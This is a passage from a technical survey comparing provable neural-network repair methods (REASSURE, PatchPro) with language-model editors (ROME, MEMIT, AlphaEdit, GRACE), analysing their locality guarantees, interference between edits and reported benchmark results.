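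- Two neighbouring linear regions have different specifications. The output on their common border may violate both.

These cases are compatible with Fu and Li's theorems if the theorems are about one specification that applies everywhere, such as a safety property for an aircraft. A list of misclassified images usually isn't a specification of this kind, because each image has its own correct label.

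### How it compares in experiments

Fu and Li compared REASSURE with PRDNN (the decoupled method of Sotoudeh and Thakur), fine-tuning and full retraining. On MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits, they repaired a small classifier's errors on up to 100 images. REASSURE changed the outputs on ordinary images less than the other three methods did.

A second experiment used HCAS, a simplified aircraft collision-avoidance system whose networks take three inputs. A safety property requires the advice "strong right" when an intruder is near and approaching from the left, and one of the networks violated it in 87 linear regions. Fu and Li compared REASSURE only with PRDNN, since fine-tuning and retraining cannot guarantee anything for a whole region. REASSURE changed the rest of the network's behaviour less than PRDNN did.

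Tao and colleagues later ran their own comparison, which is useful because researchers tend to choose tests that suit their own methods. They repaired 100 foggy digits in each of three classifiers, then measured drawdown on clean digits and generalization to 9,000 other foggy digits. Each cell below gives drawdown, generalization and repair time.

| Layers × width | REASSURE | PRDNN | APRNN |
|---|---|---|---|
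| 3 × 100 | 0%, 0%, 490 s | 2.13%, 23.34%, 187 s | 1.28%, 31.53%, 5 s |
| 9 × 100 | 0%, 0%, 1,503 s | 9.55%, 9.18%, 11 s | 2.72%, 19.13%, 92 s |
| 9 × 200 | 0%, 0%, 15,356 s | 3.92%, 6.55%, 15 s | 1.38%, 24.69%, 372 s |

REASSURE had the same result as the lookup table in the same study, with no loss and no gain. The choice between the two makes little difference for images with no common structure. The linear regions around the 100 repaired foggy digits evidently contained almost none of the other foggy digits.

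The patches are also large. A patch needs one row of weights for every hidden unit in the network, because every unit contributes an inequality. For the smallest classifier, which has 89,610 parameters, Tao and colleagues calculate that each repaired region adds 164,851 more. Repairing 500 regions of the 9 × 100 classifier increased its size from 150,210 parameters to about 318 million, and running one image through the repaired network took a minute and used 8 GB of graphics memory. With APRNN and PRDNN, the size of the repaired network doesn't depend on how much is repaired.

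### Patches on hidden states

A patch doesn't have to start at the input. Fu and Li split the network into an early part $f_1$ and a late part $f_2$, so that $f(x) = f_2(f_1(x))$, and build the patch for $f_2$ alone:

$$\hat f(x) = f_2(f_1(x)) + h_A(f_1(x), \gamma)$$

The region $A$ is now a set of hidden states. This is feature-space repair, and it makes repairing large networks tractable because $f_2$ has fewer units and usually fewer inputs. Fu and Li applied it to a modified AlexNet, an image classifier with about 60 million parameters, to correct its classification of photographs like those in the SqueezeNet experiments. Both REASSURE and PRDNN corrected the classification of every photograph on the list. REASSURE left the outputs on validation images almost unchanged, while fine-tuning and retraining changed them more.

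The patch remains sound after the move, since any input whose hidden state falls in $A$ receives an allowed output. The locality theorem also still holds, but it now describes hidden states, not which inputs the patch affects. Suppose the early part of the network computes $f_1(x) = |x|$, which takes only two ReLUs. A patch on hidden states between 1.9 and 2.1, meant for inputs near 2, acts equally on inputs near -2. In a deep network, nobody can list in advance the inputs that share a small region of hidden states, so the only evidence about which inputs the patch affects comes from measuring the patched network on validation images.

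The same effect could help generalization. If the early layers map a question and its paraphrase to nearby hidden states, one patch could correct both. This rarely happens on raw inputs, as the foggy digits show.

PatchPro, a method by Chi and colleagues, instead uses a ball around each known input as its region. The ball contains every image whose pixels each differ from the original's by at most $r$. An indicator checks whether a new input lies in the ball and outputs yes or no, with no ramp between them. The correction is a small neural network rather than an affine function, so one patch can cover a ball that crosses many linear regions.

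To obtain a proof, Chi and colleagues train the patch with a verifier called DeepPoly. For each wrong class, DeepPoly computes an upper bound, valid across the whole ball, on how far that class's score could exceed the right class's score. Training pushes these bounds down. Once they are all negative, the network classifies every image in the ball correctly. If training stalls, PatchPro splits the ball in two along one input dimension and trains again on the pieces, where the bounds are tighter. If some bounds are still not negative after a fixed number of rounds, PatchPro may return a network without a guarantee. Chi and colleagues report provable repair in 100% of their cases on several high-dimensional datasets.

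PatchPro gives up some locality by design. For an input outside every ball, it uses a heuristic to pick existing patches and adds their outputs to the network's, to try to make the network more robust there too. This improves generalization, but it changes the network's original function outside the repaired regions. For large networks, Chi and colleagues also build their patches on hidden states.

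Neither method carries over directly to a language model. REASSURE requires everything after the patch to be piecewise linear, but attention in later layers is not. A patch inside a transformer can provably fix the output of one feed-forward block, but that doesn't determine which token the model predicts. Research on provable repair of transformers has so far concentrated on weight changes. *WARP* (2026) reports that earlier provable methods for transformers focused on the final classification layer, which typically has two to five output classes in standard language benchmarks, and that methods for inner layers had worked only on small feed-forward networks. *WARP* extends provable repair to the inner layers of transformers by solving a convex quadratic program, an optimisation problem whose best solution can be computed efficiently. The guarantee covers every sample in the repair set,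 so this is a point repair.

### Five questions for an editor

GRACE and SERAC also keep the model's weights and add something that acts only sometimes. Five questions separate an editor of this kind from a local patch network with proofs, and they apply to ROME and MEMIT too:

1. Is the original function kept? The original network should still run unchanged, and every input outside the patched region should get its old output.
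2. Is there a gate with a known region? It should be possible to describe, before running any input, the set on which the gate opens. The description should also state whether the set contains inputs or hidden states.
3. Is the output inside the region fixed by proof? The proof has to cover every member of the region, including those that nobody has tested.
4. Are overlapping patches reconciled? If two gates open for the same input, a rule should determine the output, and the output should still be allowed.
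5. Does a new patch leave old ones valid? Otherwise every edit requires a fresh check of all the earlier ones.

The patches discussed so far, and the lookup table, give these answers:

| Question | REASSURE | PatchPro | Lookup table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original function kept? | Yes, except in a thin strip around each region | Not for inputs that receive a patch by heuristic | Yes |
| Gate with a known region? | Yes, a linear region and its strip | Yes for the balls | Yes, the listed inputs |
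| Output fixed by proof? | Yes | Yes, if training reaches a proof | Yes |
| Overlaps reconciled? | Yes for one shared specification, not always for several | It adds the patches together, although it trains each one separately | Yes, each input has one entry |
| Old patches stay valid? | Yes, if the slope is steep enough | Yes, if the balls do not overlap | Yes |

A lookup table passes all five because they test only whether a developer can say exactly what an edit does. They do not test whether the region also contains the paraphrases that the edit should reach, which for language has been addressed only by measurements on actual prompts.

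## Edits that rewrite weights: ROME and MEMIT

ROME and MEMIT have no gate. They change weights that the model uses for every token of every prompt, so any protection for other prompts has to come from how they choose the new weights. ROME works in four steps:

1. Choose a layer.
2. Compute a key for the subject, such as the Eiffel Tower.
3. Search for a value that makes the model produce the new answer.
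4. Change the layer's matrix $W_{out}$ so that the key retrieves the value.

### Choosing the layer

Meng and colleagues chose the layer by causal tracing, which runs the model three times on the same prompt. The clean run records every hidden state. The corrupted run adds random noise to the vectors of the subject's tokens, so the model usually gets the answer wrong. The third run repeats the corrupted run but restores one hidden state from the clean run. If the right answer becomes much more probable, that hidden state carried information about the fact.

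"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" traced 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL already knew. Adding noise lowered the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. Restoring a single hidden state in layer 15, at the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 percentage points. Restoring the feed-forward outputs of ten neighbouring layers at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for the attention outputs. ROME therefore edits a feed-forward block in a middle layer and takes its key from the last subject token. In tests across layers, edits generalized best at the 18th of the model's 48 layers, close to the layer identified by tracing.

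These are averages over many facts. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, asked whether tracing one particular fact predicts where an editor can change it. They traced 652 facts that GPT-J completes correctly and used ROME to edit each fact at nine layers. They measured success as the rise in the new answer's probability, as a fraction of the largest possible rise. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and the tracing effect alone explained 1.6%. Together they explained 94.8%. At layer 6, ROME's default for this model, facts with a stronger tracing effect were slightly harder to edit (correlation of -0.13).

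ROME scored above 96% at every layer except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues got the same result with paraphrase and neighbourhood scores, a second dataset and other editors, including MEMIT. Tracing explained about 3% more of the variation when they changed the task to one that closely resembles tracing, in which the editor must make the model give the right answer despite the noise. They suggest that many layers could store a given fact and only some happen to, so an edit in one layer can override what others contribute. Their evidence covers short English prompts and models of up to 6 billion parameters.

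Tracing helped identify the last subject token as the right place to edit, but editing where a fact is stored doesn't explain why ROME spares other facts. Many of the 652 facts appeared to be stored in layers 1-3 or 16-20 of GPT-J, yet editing around layer 6 still changed them. Even if tracing located a fact perfectly, it would only identify a matrix that all other prompts also use.

### The key and the value

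The key is the vector $k$ that enters $W_{out}$ at the last token of the subject. It depends on the text before the subject, so ROME uses the model to generate 50 random openings of 2 to 10 tokens, places the subject after each one and averages the resulting vectors:

$$k_* = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} k(x_j + s)$$

Here $x_j$ is an opening and $s$ is the subject. No real prompt is likely to produce exactly this average.

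The key also contains no information about the relation. The model processes text from left to right, so its hidden state at "Tower" is the same in "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and "The Eiffel Tower was completed in". An edit that acts on this state changes the block's output by the same amount in both prompts, although only the first is about the city.

The value $v_*$ is the vector that the block should output at this token. ROME keeps the weights fixed and adjusts a candidate vector $z$ by gradient descent to minimise

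$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} -\log P_z\big[o^* \mid x_j + p\big] \;+\; D_{KL}\big(P_z[\,\cdot \mid p'\,]\;\|\;P[\,\cdot \mid p'\,]\big)$$

$P_z$ is the model's prediction when $z$ replaces the block's output. The first term is small if the new object $o^*$, Rome, is probable after the prompt $p$ with various openings. The second term compares predictions for the prompt $p'$, "The Eiffel Tower is a", with those of the original model, which discourages edits that change the model's predictions about what kind of thing the tower is. This partly makes up for the missing information about the relation, but it penalizes changes on only one prompt and does not constrain the others.

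Gradient descent doesn't guarantee that Rome will rank first with the vector it finds.

### Deriving the update

ROME treats $W_{out}$, written $W$ from here on, as a memory that maps a set of earlier keys to their values. The keys are the columns of a matrix $K$ and the values the columns of $V$. The new matrix $\hat W$ should fit these pairs as closely as possible and return exactly $v_*$ for $k_*$:

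$$\min_{\hat W}\ \|\hat W K - V\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat W k_* = v_*$$

This is a least-squares problem with an equality constraint, which has an exact solution:

1. Let $C = KK^\top$, and assume that the original $W$ already minimises the squared error. Then $WC = VK^\top$.
2. Introduce a vector $\Lambda$ of Lagrange multipliers for the constraint. Setting the derivative to zero gives $\hat W C = VK^\top + \Lambda k_*^\top$.
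3. Subtract the equation in step 1 to get $(\hat W - W)C = \Lambda k_*^\top$, and therefore $\hat W = W + \Lambda k_*^\top C^{-1}$.
4. Insert this into the constraint. It becomes $Wk_* + \Lambda\,(k_*^\top C^{-1}k_*) = v_*$, which determines $\Lambda$.

The change to the matrix is

$$\Delta = \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,k_*^\top C^{-1}}{k_*^\top C^{-1}k_*}$$

The keys that a model stored during training are unknown, so Meng and colleagues estimate $C$, the uncentred covariance of the keys, from a sample of Wikipedia text.

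The assumption in step 1 looks strong, because language models don't learn by solving this least-squares problem. Gupta, Sajnani and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *A Unified Framework for Model Editing*, avoid the assumption by replacing $V$ with $WK$, the original matrix's outputs for the earlier keys, and get the same solution. ROME can therefore be understood as changing the block's outputs for earlier keys as little as possible, whether or not those outputs were right.

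For any key $k$, the block's output shifts by

$$\Delta k = (v_* - Wk_*)\,s(k), \qquad s(k) = \frac{k_*^\top C^{-1}k}{k_*^\top C^{-1}k_*}$$

The change has the same direction for every prompt, and only its size varies. The number $s(k)$ is the share of the edit that a key $k$ receives, and it equals 1 for $k_*$.

### How other keys share in the edit

A key in GPT-2 XL has 6,400 entries, but a two-entry example shows how the shares behave. Let $k_* = (1, 1)$. If $C$ is the identity matrix, the share is $s(k) = 0.5k_1 + 0.5k_2$, so the keys (0, 1) and (1, 0) each receive half of the edit.

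Now suppose the earlier keys were one copy of (1, 0) and four copies of (0, 1). Then $C$ is diagonal with entries 1 and 4, and the share becomes $s(k) = 0.8k_1 + 0.2k_2$.

| Key | Share if $C$ is the identity | Share if $C = \mathrm{diag}(1, 4)$ |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), the edited key | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| (1, 0) | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| (2, 2) | 2 | 2 |
| (1, -1) | 0 | 0.6 |
| (1, -4) | -1.5 | 0 |

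The update now disturbs the rare key more so that it disturbs the common key (0, 1) less. This is the best compromise by ROME's own measure, the sum of the squared shares of the edit that the five earlier keys receive. That sum is $0.8^2 + 4 \times 0.2^2 = 0.8$, and it would be 1.25 if each key received half of the edit.

The shares of (0, 1) and (1, 0) still add up to 1, because the share is a linear function, the two keys sum to the edited key (1, 1), and the edited key has to receive the whole edit. So no choice of $C$, and no other linear update that delivers the whole edit, can bring both shares to zero. The covariance only changes how the interference is divided between the two keys.

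The key (2, 2) receives twice the edit. ROME's update has no boundary, and its effect grows without limit along some directions, whereas a local patch network returns zero a short distance outside its region.

ROME's original formula has an explicit mechanism for preserving other facts, the covariance $C$, which steers the change away from common keys. It reduces the average damage but doesn't rule out damage to any particular key. Some later descriptions leave $C$ out. Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, print the formula without it, which is correct only if $C$ is the identity, and write that ROME has no explicit mechanism for preserving other facts.

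### MEMIT: a softer fit over several layers

ROME's constraint covers one key. To insert many facts at once, Meng and colleagues drop the constraint and let MEMIT minimise the squared error on old and new pairs together. If $K_1$ holds the new keys, $M_1$ the new values and $R = M_1 - WK_1$ the differences between the new values and the current outputs, the solution is

$$\Delta = RK_1^\top\,(C_0 + K_1K_1^\top)^{-1}, \qquad C_0 = \lambda\,\mathbb{E}[kk^\top]$$

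The expected value again comes from a sample of text. The factor $\lambda$ sets the weight of the old keys relative to the new ones, and 15,000 is a typical choice.

For a single edit to a single layer, this update equals ROME's multiplied by $q/(1+q)$, where $q = k_*^\top C_0^{-1}k_*$. In the example with diagonal entries 1 and 4, $q$ is 1.25 and the factor is about 0.56. The edited key then receives 0.56 of the edit, (1, 0) receives 0.44 and (0, 1) receives 0.11. Compared with ROME, the interference and the edit shrink in the same proportion.

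MEMIT also spreads each edit over several layers, six in the case of GPT-J, on the grounds that smaller changes to each matrix are more robust:

1. For each fact, gradient descent finds a vector $z$ that would produce the new answer if it replaced the hidden state at the last of the six layers.
2. MEMIT compares $z$ with the current hidden state there and updates the earliest layer to supply one sixth of the difference.
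3. It runs the model again, because the change alters the keys in all later layers, and updates the next layer to supply one fifth of what remains.
4. It carries on in this way until the last layer, which has to supply everything still missing.

Each layer would contribute an equal part if every fit were exact. Since the fits are approximate, the model approaches the target $z$ but may not reach it.

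Gupta and colleagues tested MEMIT's softer objective without spreading edits across layers, comparing it with a stabilised version of ROME on single edits to one layer. The two performed almost identically. Both reached 100% efficacy on GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, and neighbourhood scores on GPT-2 XL were 75.3 for ROME and 75.2 for MEMIT. Spreading the edits helped mainly in large batches, after about 1,000 facts for GPT-2 XL and 4,000 for GPT-J.

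They then built the missing counterpart, a batch editor with ROME's equality constraint. EMMET requires the new matrix to return the exact value for every key in the batch, and its solution is

$$\Delta = R\,(K_1^\top C_0^{-1}K_1)^{-1}K_1^\top C_0^{-1}$$

With one key in the batch, this reduces to ROME's formula. With several, the keys must be linearly independent, meaning that no key is a linear combination of the others. Gupta and colleagues added 0.1 to the diagonal of the matrix in brackets because it was nearly non-invertible. This stabilises the calculation, but the equalities no longer hold exactly. In GPT-2 XL, they could not hold in general for the largest batch, 10,000 facts, even without this change, because each key has 6,400 entries and so at most 6,400 keys can be independent.

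EMMET and MEMIT performed almost identically up to that batch size, and they harmed the model's performance on other language tasks to a similar degree. Gupta and colleagues had expected exact constraints to do less harm. Their explanation is that the key is only an approximation, averaged over contexts, so matching it exactly gains little.

### Compared with the linear program of provable repair

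ROME's derivation resembles point repair of a decoupled network. Both methods edit one layer, express the effect of the edit as a linear function of the unknown weights, and solve for the smallest change that meets a constraint. Their constraints cover different things.

| | Point repair | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condition that the solution meets | Inequalities on the network's final output | An equality on one block's output, for an averaged key | None exactly |
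| What it minimises | The change in the weights | The squared change in the block's outputs for earlier keys | The same, plus the squared error on the new facts |
| How other inputs enter | As further constraints, if the user lists them | As part of the quantity to minimise | As part of the quantity to minimise |
| If there is no solution | The solver proves it for the chosen layer | This never happens for a non-zero key | This never happens |

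ROME always finds a solution because its constraint only fixes a vector partway through the model. Whether the model then predicts the intended token depends on the gradient descent that chose $v_*$. Point repair constrains the final output instead, so a solution guarantees the repair, but one may not exist.

An engineer could add hard constraints to ROME's problem, for example that the block's output must stay the same for the Louvre. In the two-dimensional example, this would require a share of exactly zero for (0, 1). The only remaining solution is $s(k) = k_1$, which also applies the whole edit to (1, 0).

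### Why no locality theorem follows

In *Neuron-Level Sequential Editing for Large Language Models*, Jiang, Fang and colleagues (2024) state a strict locality requirement, that the edited model gives the original output for every unedited input. REASSURE has a theorem of this kind for inputs away from the patch. ROME can't have one, by an argument that depends on three premises.

*The change is linear in the key*, as the formula for $\Delta k$ shows. The same matrix acts at every token, so a prompt of twenty tokens has twenty keys, each with its own change. MEMIT's change is also linear in the key at each layer it edits.

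*A linear change vanishes only on a hyperplane.* The share $s(k)$ is zero only if $k$ is perpendicular to $C^{-1}k_*$. In two dimensions, these keys form a line through the origin, and in 6,400 dimensions they form a subspace of 6,399 dimensions, which has no volume. Every other key receives some of the edit. With a batch of edits, the unaffected subspace is usually smaller because a key must be perpendicular to more directions.

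*Real hidden states rarely lie exactly on that hyperplane.* This is an assumption about language models, not a theorem. Nothing in ordinary training or in ROME's calculation puts the keys of unrelated prompts there, and the covariance only makes the shares of common keys small on average. Floating-point rounding can erase a very small shift, but it gives no guarantee for an untested prompt.

Under these premises, the edit changes at least one hidden state in almost every prompt, including prompts about football or tax law. A guarantee that ROME leaves the model's function unchanged outside some neighbourhood of prompts about the Eiffel Tower would be false.

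In ROME's defence, users see tokens, not hidden states, and a shift too small to change which token ranks first leaves the answer to the prompt unchanged. The measurements support this for most prompts. One ROME edit to GPT-2 XL lowered the neighbourhood score only from 78.1% to 75.4% and narrowed the average gap between the two probabilities from 5.0 to 4.2 percentage points.

Turning this reply into a proof would take two more quantities. One is the output margin $m$, the gap between the scores of the highest-ranked token and the runner-up. The other is a bound $B$ on how strongly the later layers can amplify a change. If the edit shifts the hidden states by a combined length of $\|\delta\|$, and no token's score can move by more than $B\|\delta\|$, the top token stays the same as long as

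$$2B\,\|\delta\| < m$$

The factor of 2 allows for one score falling while another rises. With a margin of 3 and a shift of 0.2, the proof works if $B$ is below 7.5. The margin is easy to read from the model's output, but the bound is hard to obtain for layers with attention, and a useful value of $B$ would probably hold only near particular states. ROME and MEMIT provide neither the margin nor the bound.

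A single run is enough to check any known prompt, so a bound would be worth computing only if it covered a whole set of hidden states, including those of prompts nobody has written down.

### What AlphaEdit guarantees

One way around the third premise is to choose the edit so that important keys do lie in the unaffected subspace. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, collect the keys of facts to preserve in a matrix $K_0$, typically from 100,000 randomly chosen Wikipedia facts. They then compute a projection matrix $P$ that removes from any update the directions that these keys use, so that

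$$\Delta P K_0 = 0 \quad\text{and therefore}\quad (W + \Delta P)K_0 = WK_0$$

The block's output then stays the same for every key in $K_0$ and every linear combination of those keys, no matter how large the edit is.

This locality guarantee can extend to the model's final answer. If the keys at all tokens of a prompt lie in the protected subspace of each edited layer, the first edited layer gives its old output, so the next layer receives its old input, and so on up to the predicted token. The argument needs no output margin and no bound on later layers, because no layer's output changes. But the guarantee covers keys, so it does not establish that a new prompt is unaffected until someone has checked that prompt's keys against the protected subspace.

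AlphaEdit's experiments relax the condition $\Delta P K_0 = 0$. Gupta and colleagues point out that in practice the sampled keys include enough independent ones to make $C_0$ invertible. Only a zero update then satisfies the condition exactly, so a strict projection would block every edit. Fang and colleagues therefore treat a direction as unused if its eigenvalue in $K_0K_0^\top$, which measures how much the sampled keys use it, is at most 0.01. If this cut-off applies to the sum over all keys, as in their formula, no sampled key has a component longer than 0.1 in the directions left open to the edit, so its output changes a little. If it applied to an average over 100,000 keys instead, it would limit only the average change, and the outputs for a few keys could change much more.

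Protecting one key also shifts interference to others. In the two-dimensional example, protecting (0, 1) leaves only the first coordinate free, so if the edited key receives the whole edit, (1, 0) does too. Protecting (1, 0) as well would make the edit impossible.

The neighbourhood scores roughly indicate how many related prompts fall outside the protection. When Fang and colleagues used AlphaEdit to make 2,000 sequential edits to the 8-billion-parameter LLaMA3, the score fell from 89.5 to 67.9. MEMIT's score fell to 51.6 in the same test, so the projection helps considerably. Suresh and Hariharan repeated the AlphaEdit run with the published code and obtained 69.0. On the smaller Llama3.2-1B, which the original study did not include, the score fell from 85.1 to 60.0.

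Earlier edits get weaker protection than the sampled facts. AlphaEdit adds the term $\|\Delta P K_p\|^2$ to the quantity it minimises, where $K_p$ holds the keys of previous edits. This penalises changes to those edits but doesn't prevent them. Fang and colleagues nevertheless write that previously updated knowledge remains unaffected. When Suresh and Hariharan continued to 10,000 edits, performance was stable up to 3,000 and declined after about 5,000. They call the protection "bounded rather than unconditional". Every later edit has to fit within a fixed number of free directions, calculated once from one sample of keys.

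### The five questions applied

The questions set out for local patch networks give the following answers:

| Question | ROME | MEMIT | AlphaEdit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original function kept? | No, the edit shifts hidden states in almost every prompt | No, and it does so in several layers | Only for protected keys, and approximately in practice |
| Gate with a known region? | No gate | No gate | No gate, but a known protected subspace |
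| Output fixed by proof? | Only one block's output, for the averaged key | No | No, because a penalty on the size of the change can leave the edit incomplete |
| Overlaps reconciled? | No, successive changes simply add up | Approximately, within one batch | Approximately |
| Old patches stay valid? | No | Not by proof | Not by proof |

The last two answers for ROME follow from the share formula. Suppose an engineer edits the key (1, 1) and later edits the key (1, 0), and the covariance is the identity matrix. The share for the later edit is $s(k) = k_1$, so the key (1, 1) receives the full later change in addition to its own. MEMIT handles both edits together if they arrive in one batch, after removing contradictory requests, such as two different cities for the Eiffel Tower. For edits that arrive in rounds, Jiang and colleagues add the edited keys to the covariance after each round, which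 gives earlier edits the same soft protection as older knowledge.

Anyone with ROME's key and covariance can calculate the share for any token of any prompt, so an engineer could set a threshold and apply the edit only where the share is close to 1. This gate on hidden states would have to run as an extra component beside the original matrix, because a single matrix applies the same linear map to every input.

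## Edits that act within a radius: GRACE

GRACE is an extra component of this kind, and it wraps one layer of the model.

Hartvigsen and colleagues designed GRACE for a deployed model whose errors are found one at a time. For each error, the editor receives only the faulty prompt and the right answer, without paraphrases, the model's training data or practice edits. After each edit, the model should give the new answer, keep all earlier edits and behave as before on the data it was trained for.

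### The codebook

Each entry in GRACE's codebook has a key, a value, a deferral radius and the answer the edit should produce. The key is the hidden state that entered the wrapped layer when the model read the faulty prompt.

When a new prompt arrives, GRACE takes the hidden state $q$ entering the layer, finds the nearest key by Euclidean distance and compares that distance with the key's radius:

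$$\text{output} = \begin{cases} v_i & \text{if } \|q - k_i\| < \epsilon_i \\ f^{\,l}(q) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad i = \arg\min_j \|q - k_j\|$$

Here $f^{\,l}$ is the original layer, and $k_i$, $v_i$ and $\epsilon_i$ are the key, value and radius of the nearest entry. The hidden states within a key's radius form a ball centered on that key.

GRACE finds a value by gradient descent. It freezes the model's weights and adjusts only the new vector for 100 steps to make the right answer more probable.

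GRACE also requires choosing which token's hidden state to compare with the keys. In classifiers, Hartvigsen and colleagues copy the value to every token. In language models, they compare and replace only the hidden state of the prompt's last token, such as "of" in "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of". That state depends on the whole prompt, so a GRACE key, unlike ROME's, contains information about the relation.

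### Add, expand and split

A new entry starts with a default radius $\epsilon_{init}$, the one setting that is peculiar to GRACE. For each edit, GRACE finds the key nearest to the new hidden state and does one of three things:

- **Add.** If the codebook is empty, or the distance is greater than the nearest key's radius plus $\epsilon_{init}$, GRACE creates a new entry with the default radius.
- **Expand.** If the distance is smaller and the nearest entry has the same answer, GRACE creates no new entry. It increases the old radius by $\epsilon_{init}$, so that the ball takes in the new hidden state.
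- **Split.** If the distance is smaller and the answers differ, GRACE creates a new entry and sets both radii to half the distance between the two keys.

Expansion lets one entry serve several phrasings. In one of the paper's experiments, three questions about the voice type of the singer Gemma Bosini share a key whose value produces "soprano".

The paper is inconsistent about whether expanding a radius changes the value. The printed algorithm keeps the old value, but the text describes training that updates an existing pair. If the value changes, the earlier edits that depend on it need checking again.

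### What holds by construction

If the queried hidden state lies outside every radius, the wrapped layer computes exactly what it did before. GRACE changes no other layer, so the model gives the same next-token probabilities as the original. This follows directly from the inference rule and requires no assumptions about training or the later layers, so it holds even for untested prompts.

ROME lacks this property, AlphaEdit has it only approximately in practice, and REASSURE has it only with a steep enough ramp. GRACE needs no ramp because its gate is either open or closed.

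If the implementation queries the codebook again at each generated token, the guarantee holds for longer answers only if the hidden states at those tokens also lie outside every radius.

The sharp gate makes the layer's output jump at the edge of the ball. For example, if a layer returns its input unchanged and an edit has its key at 0, a radius of 1 and a stored value of 5, an input of 0.99 gives 5 and an input of 1.01 gives 1.01. Fu and Li require the repaired network to be continuous, which is reasonable for a controller that should react similarly to similar situations. A jump matters less in a language model because prompts are separate points. But if a prompt's hidden state lies almost exactly on the edge, a rounding difference between two machines could change the answer. An engineer can measure how far any known prompt is from the edge.

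As in feature-space repair, the guarantee applies to hidden states and doesn't specify which prompts produce them. You can check a particular prompt by running it and measuring the distance, but nobody can list all the sentences that fall inside a ball of radius 1. How often unrelated prompts fall inside it has to be measured.

### What is not proved inside a ball

Within a ball, the wrapped layer always returns the same vector. That does not fix the model's answer, because the differences between prompts survive in two ways:

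- In the GPT2-XL experiments, GRACE replaces an output inside the feed-forward block. The model then adds the block's result to the incoming hidden state, which differs from prompt to prompt.
- Attention in later layers reads the other tokens, which GRACE leaves as they were.

Two prompts in the same ball can receive the same value and still produce different answers. Gradient descent fits the value to one prompt. Running the edited model on that prompt shows whether the edit worked there, but doesn't test the other prompts in the ball.

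In REASSURE's feature-space repair, the later layers receive information about the input only through the patched hidden state, and the linear program checks the final output over the whole region. GRACE patches the hidden state of one token among many and checks only one point.

GRACE could close this gap by replacing the last token's complete hidden state after the model's final layer, because the next token would then depend only on the stored value. A single run would prove that every prompt in the ball gets the same first token, but the proof would not cover the rest of a longer answer. This is an inference from the architecture, and Hartvigsen and colleagues did not build such a version. Their results suggest that it would work badly. In GPT2-XL, edits succeeded less consistently in layers after the one they chose, the 36th of 48, and in the T5 model a late block generalized poorly.

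### How a later edit can undo an earlier one

The codebook rules do not guarantee that edits persist. The following example, derived from the printed algorithm, does not appear in the paper. Let hidden states be points on a line, and let $\epsilon_{init} = 1$.

| Edit | Hidden state | Answer | Operation | Codebook afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | Rome | Add | Key 0, radius 1 |
| Second | 1.5 | Rome | Expand, since 1.5 is less than 1 + 1 | Key 0, radius 2 |
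| Third | -1.2 | Oslo | Split, since 1.2 is less than 2 + 1 | Key 0, radius 0.6; key -1.2, radius 0.6 |

After the second edit, the prompt at 1.5 lies inside the ball and receives the value for Rome. The ball now also contains -1.2, so a prompt there wrongly receives the same value. Someone reports this error, and the third edit corrects it but shrinks the first key's radius to 0.6. The prompt at 1.5 is now outside every ball, so the original layer takes over and the model gives its old wrong answer again, without the algorithm reporting that the edit was lost.

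Leaving the old radius at 2 would preserve the second edit here, but an edit can also be lost without any radius shrinking. Suppose the second edit is at 1.9 instead of 1.5, so that the first key again expands to radius 2. A third edit at 3.1 is far enough away for GRACE to add a new key with radius 1. The key nearest to 1.9 is now the one at 3.1, at a distance of 1.2, which is outside the new key's radius. GRACE checks only the nearest key, so the gate stays closed whatever the third answer is, even though 1.9 is still within the first key's radius.

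Both lost edits had been absorbed into another edit's entry. An edit with its own key is safer. GRACE never alters the layers below, so the edit's hidden state can't change and its distance from its own key is always zero. Splitting can reduce the key's radius, but not to zero unless another key is at exactly the same point.

REASSURE's incremental-repair corollary rules out losses of this kind. The original network determines the shape of each region and stays fixed, so later patches cannot shrink the region. GRACE's balls are not fixed in this way, and each new edit can change the neighbouring balls. The comparison is slightly unfair, since the corollary assumes one specification for all regions, while each GRACE edit has its own answer. Tao and colleagues showed that REASSURE also has trouble when regions have different specifications.

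The simplest change that restores a guarantee is to give every edit its own key and value, and never to expand. Each edited prompt would then get the value that corrected it, however many edits follow. For the T5 model in the paper, 1,000 entries would take up 1,537,000 numbers, about 2.6% of the model's parameters. A version that uses less memory would keep a list of the hidden states of absorbed edits, check them after every change to the codebook, and give any edit that has dropped out its own key. It would repeat the check until no edit drops out, which must happen eventually because each repetition gives an absorbed edit its own key. If expansions retrain the shared value, the editor would also have to rerun the prompts that use it.

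The printed algorithm fails when a user edits the same prompt twice with different answers. Suppose a user edits a prompt to name a new prime minister, then edits it again after the next election. The two keys are identical but the answers differ, so the algorithm sets both radii to half the distance between the keys, which is zero. Neither entry can then act, and the model returns to its original answer. Overwriting the old value when a key repeats would solve this.

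These changes protect only the edited prompts. The region around each key can still shrink, so a paraphrase that works now may stop working after the next edit.

### The original results

Hartvigsen and colleagues tested GRACE on long sequences of corrections to three models:

- T5, a question-answering model with 60 million parameters, answered questions from zsRE. They measured retention on Natural Questions, the dataset on which it had been trained.
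- BERT, a classifier with about 110 million parameters, sorted US Supreme Court documents by topic. It had learned from older cases, and the labelling rules had since changed.
- GPT2-XL stood in for GPT-3, a larger model that had written biographies containing invented sentences. Each edit replaced an invented sentence with the matching one from Wikipedia.

The first two models are scored by F1 (overlap with the right answer) and accuracy. GPT2-XL is scored by perplexity, which is lower when the model assigns a text a higher probability.

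| Model | Original test data, before and after | Data to edit, before | Edit retention, after | Edits | Keys |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5 (F1) | 0.72, 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.96 | 1,000 | 137 |
| BERT (accuracy) | 0.99, 0.81 | 0.55 | 0.82 | 381 | 252 |
| GPT2-XL (perplexity, lower is better) | 15.98, 15.84 | 132.7 | 7.14 | 1,392 | 1,341 |

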